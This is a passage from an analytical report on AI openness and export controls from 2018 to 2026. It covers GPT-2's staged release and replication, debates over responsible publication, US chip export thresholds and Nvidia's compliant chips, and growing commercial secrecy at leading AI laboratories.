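By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None had released a copy of the largest GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had built one and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to other researchers. Withholding it was partly symbolic, since the copy performed significantly worse than the original, as Leahy acknowledged in an *Addendum*.

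Before the end of August, two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing in *OpenGPT-2*, and Google provided the computing. The students had never worked on language models before, but their model's results were similar to the original's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's delay offered little protection because many other people could do the same.

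The students had help that an attacker in February would have lacked. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had revealed in May, and reused many of its settings. They also used a text encoder that OpenAI had released with its smaller models. Their success is good evidence that a withheld model doesn't stay exclusive for long once its method and similar code are public. It shows less clearly that withholding achieved nothing, because the public had no copy of the full-size model for about six months.

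By November other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2, so OpenAI had little left to protect by withholding the last version. It released that version partly to complete its test of the staged process.

### Was "goes dark" a hit?

State of AI counted Benaich and Hogarth's prediction as a hit, citing only MIRI's policy and GPT-2. Grading the prediction's parts separately gives a more mixed result.

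| Part | MIRI | OpenAI and GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Event: a major institution withholds key work | Debatable | Partly right |
| Date: by 29 June 2019 | Right | Right |
| Cause: geopolitical concerns | Wrong | Wrong, on the ordinary reading |
| Instrument: the institution's own choice | Right | Right |

MIRI came closer to literally going dark, because it withheld results entirely. It is less clear whether MIRI was a major institution or its results were key work. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would consider the new research of academic interest only, and outsiders can't assess results they haven't seen. OpenAI was much more prominent, and the two largest versions of GPT-2 were still unreleased at the deadline. But OpenAI published a paper on its method from the start, so it withheld model weights, data and code more than ideas.

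The forecast was wrong about why research would be withheld. MIRI cited research speed and the danger of advancing AI, and did not mention competition between countries. OpenAI cited fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam.

The best defence of the original grade is that the surprising part was laboratories withholding research at all. In mid-2018 AI laboratories rarely withheld results for security reasons, but within a year two had done so and publicly explained why, and the prediction needed only one. "Geopolitical" can also be read broadly enough to include fear of foreign propaganda. After the foreign interference in the 2016 US election, mass-produced propaganda was plainly a foreign policy problem. OpenAI warned about disinformation campaigns and malicious actors with political aims, and it listed state-sponsored groups among those most likely to have the resources and motivation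 to misuse GPT-2.

That defence is reasonable, but OpenAI's own account of the policy counts against it. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to mainly affect attackers with low or moderate skills, and wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting state-backed groups. A laboratory worried mostly about a rival state would have little reason to choose a measure the state could easily get around.

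"Partial" would have been a fairer grade, and State of AI gave it to another prediction from the same year. The 2018 tally would then be two hits, two partials and four misses, instead of three hits, one partial and four misses.

Hogarth's June 2018 essay came closer to the reason OpenAI delayed GPT-2, which was fear of malicious actors. It still overstated how much would be withheld, since anyone could read the GPT-2 paper. OpenAI's charter had also given the right reason for publishing less, but delaying one model reduced publishing only slightly. The larger retreat came after 2020, when commercial secrecy grew.

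### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders?

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) described academic language researchers' response to the February announcement as largely negative and reported the charge that OpenAI was only seeking media attention. EFF, the digital rights group, thought the release strategy could have been much better whether or not withholding was correct, and objected to hints of danger without evidence. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, took the other side, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people would use what they released.

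The charge of publicity-seeking is one form of a more general concern, raised by Crootof (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, that a laboratory might exaggerate a risk to excuse secrecy that served its own interests. She proposed that laboratories be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge the explanation. That helps, but outsiders still depend on the laboratory's description of a system they can't test.

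Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made the most careful argument for caution in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They observed that OpenAI and its critics were both borrowing from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from this practice, and its critics took the argument that secrecy provides poor protection.

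Disclosing software flaws works well because the maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, and because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI was often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. They gave the example of criminals using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change.

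Shevlane and Dafoe also asked which readers learn something from a publication that they couldn't have worked out themselves. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, while a new idea is more useful to experts who had almost reached it. Many defenders are large technology companies with their own AI researchers, so they may need the publication less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out the other benefits of open science, which they said might still outweigh the harm.

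Some researchers replied that withholding models hurts the people trying to prevent misuse. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, argued that malicious actors could build their own models and that defenders needed to study the same tools. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, made a similar case when his team released a language model in full. The Grover team had some evidence for this view. Their largest model identified text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, which suggested that a good generator also makes a good detector.

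OpenAI's experiments partly contradicted that. A detector built on RoBERTa, which analyses text rather than generating it, did better than one built on a version of GPT-2 of equal capacity. It still had to learn from samples of GPT-2's writing, and samples from the largest version were the most useful. In May, OpenAI had released about 250,000 samples per model and setting, but not the largest model's weights. A developer can therefore give defenders much of what they need to build detectors while withholding the model.

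Some research requires access to the model itself, however. The Middlebury team could not have fine-tuned GPT-2 with samples alone, and a critic who doubted that the model was dangerous would want to test it. OpenAI gave restricted access to four groups it had chosen, which is much less than independent scrutiny. Developers faced the same difficulty with the restricted releases of 2026.

Another disagreement was over whether a laboratory should publish because somebody else soon will. OpenAI counted likely replication as a reason to release more. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The Brown copy illustrates their reasoning, since it would have been harder to build if the Grover team had withheld its code too. But if only one laboratory follows the rule, it accepts the drawbacks of secrecy and gets little of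 the protection, the same problem that ended Szilard's scheme in 1939.

Whittlestone and Ovadya, in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced these disputes to different beliefs about how large the harms are on each side, whether withholding works, and how soon more dangerous systems would arrive. GPT-2 provided some evidence that withholding provides a delay of months. It revealed little about the size of the harm, because a lack of visible misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

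OpenAI had justified the delay partly as practice for stronger models, so its case depended on when future risks would arrive. Looking back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks would come true eventually, but admitted to "a poor record" on their timing and severity. By then, anyone could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024).

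The episode changed some behaviour in 2019. The Grover team held back its largest model for several months, the AI company Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and research groups, later made six recommendations in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*. All of this was voluntary, without any government order.

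### Papers and job postings

MIRI and GPT-2 are only two cases. A 2020 forecasting question was meant to measure openness across Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. It divided the number of AI papers they published by the number of machine learning research jobs they advertised, using the job postings as a proxy for the amount of research. The ratio should fall if the companies were doing more research and publishing less of it.

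RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The ratio of AI publications to machine learning research job postings* (2020), a question archived on an online forecasting platform, asked which of five ranges would contain the 2020 ratio. The ratio had been 0.78 in 2017, 0.52 in 2018 and 0.73 in 2019. Fifty people made 66 forecasts before the question closed on 7 December, and the answer was between 0.9 and 1.2.

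| Range for 2020 | Final crowd forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 11% | 0.0121 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 38% | 0.1444 |
| Above 0.9, up to 1.2 (correct) | 40% | 0.3600 |
| Above 1.2 | 7% | 0.0049 |

The squared gaps add up to a Brier score of about 0.52, clearly better than the 0.80 that someone would have scored by giving each range 20%. But equal odds are easy to beat so late in the year. The question page gave the ratio as 0.85 on 15 October, and splitting the odds evenly between the range containing that figure and the next one up would have scored 0.50. The crowd's score is therefore weak evidence of whether people can forecast openness a year or more ahead.

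At face value, the rise in 2020 suggests that the five companies were becoming more open. The rise is larger than the figures above imply, because databases keep adding papers and postings after a year ends. The question used only the data available at the end of 2020, and on the same basis the ratios for the earlier years were 0.66, 0.44 and 0.57.

The ratio is a weak measure of openness, though, because it also rises when companies advertise fewer jobs, and hiring fell in the pandemic. If a company with 57 papers cuts its job postings from 100 to 55, its ratio rises from 0.57 to 1.04. Papers also take time to appear, so the 2020 papers partly reflect the work of people hired in earlier years. And since the ratio is based on papers, a company that published its methods but withheld its model weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would look just as open as before.

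## Export controls move from software to chips, 2018 to 2024

While OpenAI and MIRI were voluntarily withholding research, the US government was looking for a way to restrict AI by law, starting with software. By the end of 2022 it had controlled only one narrow kind of AI software, but it was restricting advanced chips and the machines that make them far more broadly.

### The search for "emerging technologies"

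In August 2018 President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act. Section 1758 requires the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and to control their export. In *Unfinished Business*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on China, Rafaelof (2021) traced the law to Chinese efforts to acquire sensitive American technology and to Beijing's policy of using civilian research for military ends.

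Officials must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread. If a technology qualifies, BIS must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public to help it choose which emerging technologies to control. Its notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had 11 examples, the last of which was "AI chipsets". The others included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and game playing, and covered most of what AI researchers were working on.

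BIS intended less drastic controls than the list suggests. It wanted to know which specific technologies within the categories mattered, and it wrote that it did not seek to extend its powers to fundamental research. Congress had told BIS three months earlier to control "emerging technology," and BIS also asked how to define the term.

### What the commenters feared

So many people wanted more time that BIS moved the deadline from 19 December to 10 January 2019. It received 246 comments.

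Technology companies argued mainly that the technology had already spread. The Internet Association, whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, called broad controls "futile and counterproductive" in its *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), because companies all over the world already sold products that recognised objects or processed language. It proposed that a technology should count as emerging only if nobody produced it abroad, and very little AI software would have passed that test. BSA, a software industry group, complained about the "exceptionally broad categories", according to FreightWaves' *BIS urged to ‘narrowly target’ emerging tech*.

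All these companies stood to lose sales, so their objections are not surprising. IBM's comment is more telling because IBM had called for new controls on a short list of technologies. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* (Schwarber, 2019) reported that IBM still found many categories full of old, widely used technology and wanted BIS to concentrate on specific non-commercial uses.

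Another fear was that new controls could require licences for foreign staff, and AI laboratories employed many of them. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that foreign nationals made up more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States, with the largest group from China. The Internet Association asked BIS to exempt transfers within a company. Venture capitalists warned that licensing would be a tremendous burden for small start-ups, and physicists made a similar argument about quantum computing, where very few people had the necessary skills.

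The universities were relieved that BIS had excluded fundamental research, but they worried that vague controls would delay scientific work. They wanted BIS to tie each control to a specific security concern and, where possible, to particular countries instead of the whole world.

In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019), director of Georgetown University's new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advised controlling the equipment that makes AI chips, but not the chips themselves or AI software. He thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, model designs, weights and datasets that a software control would have to cover. If the rule was vague, he expected careful researchers to share too little and unscrupulous ones to exploit the vagueness. He made an exception for products that invite misuse by authoritarian states, such as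 tools for censorship or mass surveillance.

### One rule on satellite images

On 6 January 2020 BIS controlled a single kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers programs for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that is good at recognising patterns in images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. A program needs a licence only if it does all of the following:

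- It has a graphical interface in which a user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house.
- It adjusts the examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less.
- It trains the network on them.
- It uses the trained network to find the same object in other images.

Such a program has clear military value, since an analyst could train it to find missile launchers. But the rule's conditions are so specific that they exclude a program with the same abilities but no graphical interface.

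The rule required a licence to export the software it covered to any country except Canada, and the only exception was for the US government. The rule was also temporary, because BIS had put the software in a holding category that lasts one year, with two possible one-year extensions if the United States asks other countries to adopt the same control.

The United States took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS therefore used its second extension, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have required a formal finding by the head of BIS.

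The control on the software apparently lapsed in January 2023, as there is no sign that it was extended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of such items, still listed that end date two years later, as did CustomsMobile's copy in June 2026. If the control has lapsed, the software is now in the residual class of goods that need a licence only for sanctioned countries, barred recipients or prohibited uses.

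### Why broad software controls came to nothing

The law gave BIS the power to control far more than this. One obstacle to broader controls was the exclusion for published material. Much of the important AI software was on public websites, so a control would not have covered it unless BIS had rewritten that exclusion.

Free software libraries also made export controls on AI software difficult. R Street Institute's *RSI Export Controls Comments* (2019) cited TensorFlow and Keras, which programmers around the world used to build AI applications, and described the popularity of such American platforms as a national advantage. Even if BIS had found a legal way to restrict these libraries, foreign developers could have continued the work without American companies, using the copies they already had.

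Leung and colleagues argued that for an export control to work, the countries imposing it need enough of the market to make the product scarce, and the product should be hard to move undetected. Most AI software meets neither condition. They pointed to the 1990s, when export controls did not stop encryption products from spreading but cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

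Their other precedent is weaker. They wrote that a 1999 law treating communications satellites as munitions helped reduce the American share of the satellite component market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. Most of that fall must have come before the law could have had any effect.

It is harder to tell how much the industry's objections mattered, because some of the delay had other causes. The advisory committee that was meant to help identify the technologies was slow. It did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, and by June 2021 it had met only twice more, without visible results. Some of the delay was also deliberate. In September 2021 the acting head of BIS told the same congressional commission that the bureau would not abandon its work with other countries just to publish controls faster, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational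 Tech Effort* (2021).

The missing list also affected foreign investment. A companion law required investors in "critical technologies" to notify CFIUS of certain deals, and those technologies included any that BIS listed as emerging. Rafaelof cited a CSET finding that American AI start-ups drew just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Because AI was largely absent from the list, investors did not have to notify CFIUS of many such deals, although CFIUS could still investigate them on its own initiative.

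BIS did use section 1758, but mostly for other things. The first "emerging technologies" it controlled, in June 2020, were 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons. In May 2022 it dropped the labels "emerging" and "foundational" because, it said, the two were hard to tell apart (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). That August it applied the section to two semiconductor materials, a technology for gas turbines, and software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

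### Flynn's advice: control the machines

A month after the satellite rule, CSET published a longer version of its advice, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020). It compared general AI software to a machine shop, and an application built with it to a tool. The general software was already available to everyone online. Flynn thought applications with military or repressive uses were worth controlling, but that existing rules covered them. BIS evidently disagreed in at least one case, since it had just written a new rule for satellite images.

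Flynn also expected software controls to damage the government's relations with AI researchers. His evidence included the outcry when OpenAI withheld its own model, GPT-2, from which he inferred that researchers would not welcome a government order to withhold theirs.

By contrast, three friendly governments could cut off nearly the whole supply of chip-making equipment, because American companies made 47% of it, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies 17%. The machines were large, delicate and few, and nobody could smuggle many of them or copy one quickly. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. It produced a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each, and could not keep up with demand.

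Flynn thought broad controls on chips were premature. He argued that if China lost access to foreign chips but could still buy the equipment to make them, it would make its own, and the United States would lose the sales and the influence. He cited the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight, as Matheny had before him. In their account, the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China substituted a local design, and the machine became the fastest in the world.

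The example is weaker evidence than they thought. The United States refused the Intel licences in 2015, but the processors were meant to upgrade a different Chinese supercomputer, Tianhe-2. TaihuLight used a separate line of Chinese processors that was already years old. It shows that China could design a fast chip, but not that the American refusal caused it to do so.

### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

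In May 2019, while BIS was still considering which technologies to control, it put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, on its Entity List along with 68 affiliates. Anyone who wanted to send them goods covered by American export rules now needed a licence. BIS cited an indictment that accused Huawei of evading sanctions on Iran.

The listing left a large gap because chips shipped from Taiwan to Chinese customers usually fell outside American export rules, even if they were made partly with American machines. Huawei designed its own chips, including AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them.

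BIS closed the gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. From 15 May 2020, a foreign factory that used certain American equipment needed a licence to make chips to Huawei's designs and ship them to Huawei. This stopped TSMC from making Huawei's own chips, but Huawei could still buy other companies' standard chips.

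On 17 August 2020 BIS extended the requirement to chips of any design, if the seller knew that Huawei was buying them or that they would go into Huawei's products. The change covered standard memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had announced in July that it did not plan to ship to Huawei after mid-September. Almost every advanced chip factory used some American equipment, so Huawei could not simply switch to another supplier.

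BIS relied on machines already in Taiwan and South Korea to claim authority over the chips they made. Flynn had wanted to keep the machines out of China and had not described this use of them.

### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS went from restricting one company to restricting a country. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and it used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made elsewhere. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions at once:

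performance score = trillions of operations per second × bit length ≥ 4,800

link speed ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. A chip can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying the operation rate by the bit length offsets this. The link speed is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding its memory. Link speed matters because training a large model can require thousands of chips working together.

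Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, carries out 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It carries out 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Its main link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip met both conditions and needed a licence.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. It had the same score of 4,992, but Nvidia had slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second, so the chip needed no licence. Nvidia also slowed the link on its next, much faster chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. The slower links were a nuisance for large training runs, but each chip could calculate as fast as before.

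In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed and added a measure of how much performance a chip packs into its area:

performance density = performance score ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Exporting a chip to China now required a licence if its score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each fell under the main threshold. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling China data-centre chips somewhat below these limits, and BIS could then require a licence. This lower tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

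The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then released the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), below the 3.2 threshold.

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | Score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
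|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia plainly designed the H20 to stay under the export-control thresholds, which was legal. The chip was poor for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which helps a lot when a trained model is answering users. The thresholds were based on computing speed, so they did not capture that advantage. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until 2025.

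In its October 2023 rule, BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries to limit resale. The rule covered sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, but Chinese companies could still rent computers in foreign data centres.

### Equipment and memory

BIS also controlled chipmaking equipment in its October 2022 package. American companies needed a licence to supply factories in China that made advanced chips, and American citizens and residents needed one to help those factories. At first the United States acted alone, which left Japanese and Dutch suppliers free to sell many comparable machines. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, though the Dutch government had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

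In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 more types of equipment and three types of software for making chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It also controlled high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung made most of the world's supply, and Huawei needed it to build competitive AI chips.

Flynn's paper was advice, but it rests on forecasts that these events help to grade.

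| Forecast | What happened by the end of 2024 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on general AI software would fail or backfire | The United States never imposed them | Untested |
| Controls on equipment would be highly effective | China could not buy the best machines, but made some advanced chips with older ones | Mostly right |
| Controls on chips, without earlier controls on equipment, would push China to make its own | China expanded production; the main chip and equipment controls came together | Partly right |

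The grade for equipment depends a good deal on SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had made using a process about five years behind TSMC's. SMIC had relied on older imported machines, which suggests that Flynn was right to want the equipment controls early. But making such chips with older machines takes more steps and wastes more silicon, and China still had no replacement for ASML's best machines.

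The forecast about chip controls is hard to test because Chinese leaders already wanted China to make its own chips. Before any of these controls existed, New America's *China's Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI's Core* described plans by Baidu and Alibaba to develop AI chips. The DigiChina version quotes President Xi Jinping's demand that core AI technologies be "firmly grasped in our own hands". The controls did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local chips.

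### The forecast about Taiwan and South Korea

Benaich and Hogarth forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war by June 2019, but it had not.

The forecast came true on 17 August 2020, about thirteen and a half months late. The rule of 15 May had already fulfilled the Taiwanese half by stopping TSMC from making Huawei's chips. The August rule extended the restrictions to the standard chips that Huawei bought from South Korea.

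The forecast was about access to foreign chip companies, which Huawei lost in 2020. A strict grader could object that both rules targeted Huawei and named neither country, and that BIS justified them by national security instead of trade. That grader might not count the forecast as correct until October 2022, when BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips for China as a whole. The State of AI Report, in a later review of its misses, also gave 2022 as the year by which chips had become central to export controls.

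On the four-part scale, the forecast got the event right but the date wrong. It was partly right about the cause, because security and trade were hard to separate in this dispute. It did not specify an instrument.

Forecasters also recognized that China was vulnerable because it relied on foreign chip production. New America noted that all of China's leading AI chip companies had signed up with TSMC for production, so even a company with an excellent design would depend on a factory in Taiwan. But forecasters did not predict, at least in print, that the American equipment in that factory would let Washington claim legal authority over the chips made there.

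### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Opponents of the controls point to the quality of Chinese models. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, reported training its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with all the chips running. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems in steps. State of AI reported that R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on three tests of mathematics and programming.

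These results are better evidence against the 2022 threshold than against chip controls in general. The H800 was a powerful American chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that local companies had taken up the difference. But a few weeks later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

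Both could be right, because a market share does not show the size of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that China once bought a million AI chips a year, 950,000 of them from Nvidia, and now buys 400,000, half of them from Nvidia. Nvidia's share has fallen from 95% to 50% and its rivals sell four times as many chips, but China buys 60% fewer chips overall. Each man also had a reason to choose his figure. Huang wanted to sell chips to China, and Kessler was defending his bureau's budget and record.

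Kessler's estimate also left out chips that Huawei had obtained earlier. Greg Allen, who had co-written the Belfer Center's 2017 forecast, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million AI chip components that Huawei had ordered through other companies. That was enough for about a million of Huawei's newer AI chips, which used two components each. The evasion weakened the controls, but it also shows how much Huawei still depended on Taiwan.

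Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took first place on a public leaderboard for web development, although State of AI cautioned that this was a lead on one task, not an overall lead. Export controls may have contributed to the gap by slowing Chinese laboratories, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips.

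## Commercial secrecy and open-weight models, 2020 to 2026

After 2020, the leading American laboratories revealed less and less about their best models, mainly to protect their business. No law stopped them from publishing their research in the early 2020s. Meanwhile other companies, first Meta and then mostly Chinese ones, let anyone download models that were only months behind the best closed ones. The forecasters of 2018 had said little about commercial secrecy and had not described it coexisting with free downloads.

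### GPT-3 and GPT-4

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2 model. The paper described the model's design and its main sources of training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights. In June it announced its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API) that let customers' programs send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and get back its answer.

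OpenAI said it was selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model because the income would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. In September 2020 it licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. The exclusive licence was purely a business arrangement, unlike the API, which does make misuse easier to stop.

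Later events offer a test of these motives. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-3 only to prevent misuse, it would have had less reason to do so as comparable models became public. In July 2022 the BigScience project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, but OpenAI still didn't release GPT-3's weights. BLOOM was a weaker model, so the test is imperfect, but the same pattern continued for years. Webster (August 2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American AI companies were keeping even their trailing models closed, with a few exceptions.

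When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the method as well. The technical report covered test results and risks but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly in earlier years.

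By then ChatGPT, launched by OpenAI in November 2022, had shown how much money AI could make. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, reported that leading companies were asking staff to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic told him that it published all its safety research but held back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. In 2023 it had given a different reason for holding back, that it did not want to speed up AI progress, which was much the same reason MIRI had given in 2018.

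### Google DeepMind's papers

Google had particular reason to regret its openness, because OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published in 2017. By 2024, as Albergotti noted, Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. The report, summarised in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, relied on seven current and former research scientists. The new rules required several approvals before publication and placed a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

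Former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that they also said it had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Fear of misuse could explain secrecy about a weakness that attackers might exploit, but not about a poor result. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

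These rules provide some evidence on Bostrom's argument that a company that forbade publication would have trouble hiring. In 2022–23 DeepMind had a 49% share of hires in research and advanced engineering across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have made DeepMind less attractive. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and were suddenly asked to build products.

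But 25% of the people who left in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI were hardly more open about their best models, and staff also mentioned pay, low morale and valuable shares in rival companies. The freedom to publish may have mattered to those who left. But the argument that scarce talent would keep the field open was weak, because people who wanted to build the most capable models had few open employers to choose from.

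### What companies disclose about a model

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as how much they pay the people who label their data.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but some of the rise in the average score came from a change in method. The researchers now asked companies to submit information and no longer relied only on what they could find themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) introduced new questions and raised the standard for several old ones, so the fall in the average score can't show how much more secretive companies became between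 2024 and 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies disclosed least about their training data and the computing power used for training. OpenAI had withheld both for GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, a much larger drop than the average, though Meta was still releasing model weights.

In 2026 a leading laboratory usually launches a model with test scores, prices and a "system card", a document that describes the model's safety tests and their results. System cards can run to hundreds of pages and contain far more about risks than OpenAI published with GPT-2. But laboratories have become less open about how their models work, and system cards rarely give a model's size or enough about its training for anyone to repeat it.

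### Papers across the whole field

The rest of the field kept publishing. By its organisers' counts, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions in 2017 and 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025. ICLR, another large conference, received about 19,500 submissions for its 2026 meeting. Stanford's AI Index counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023.

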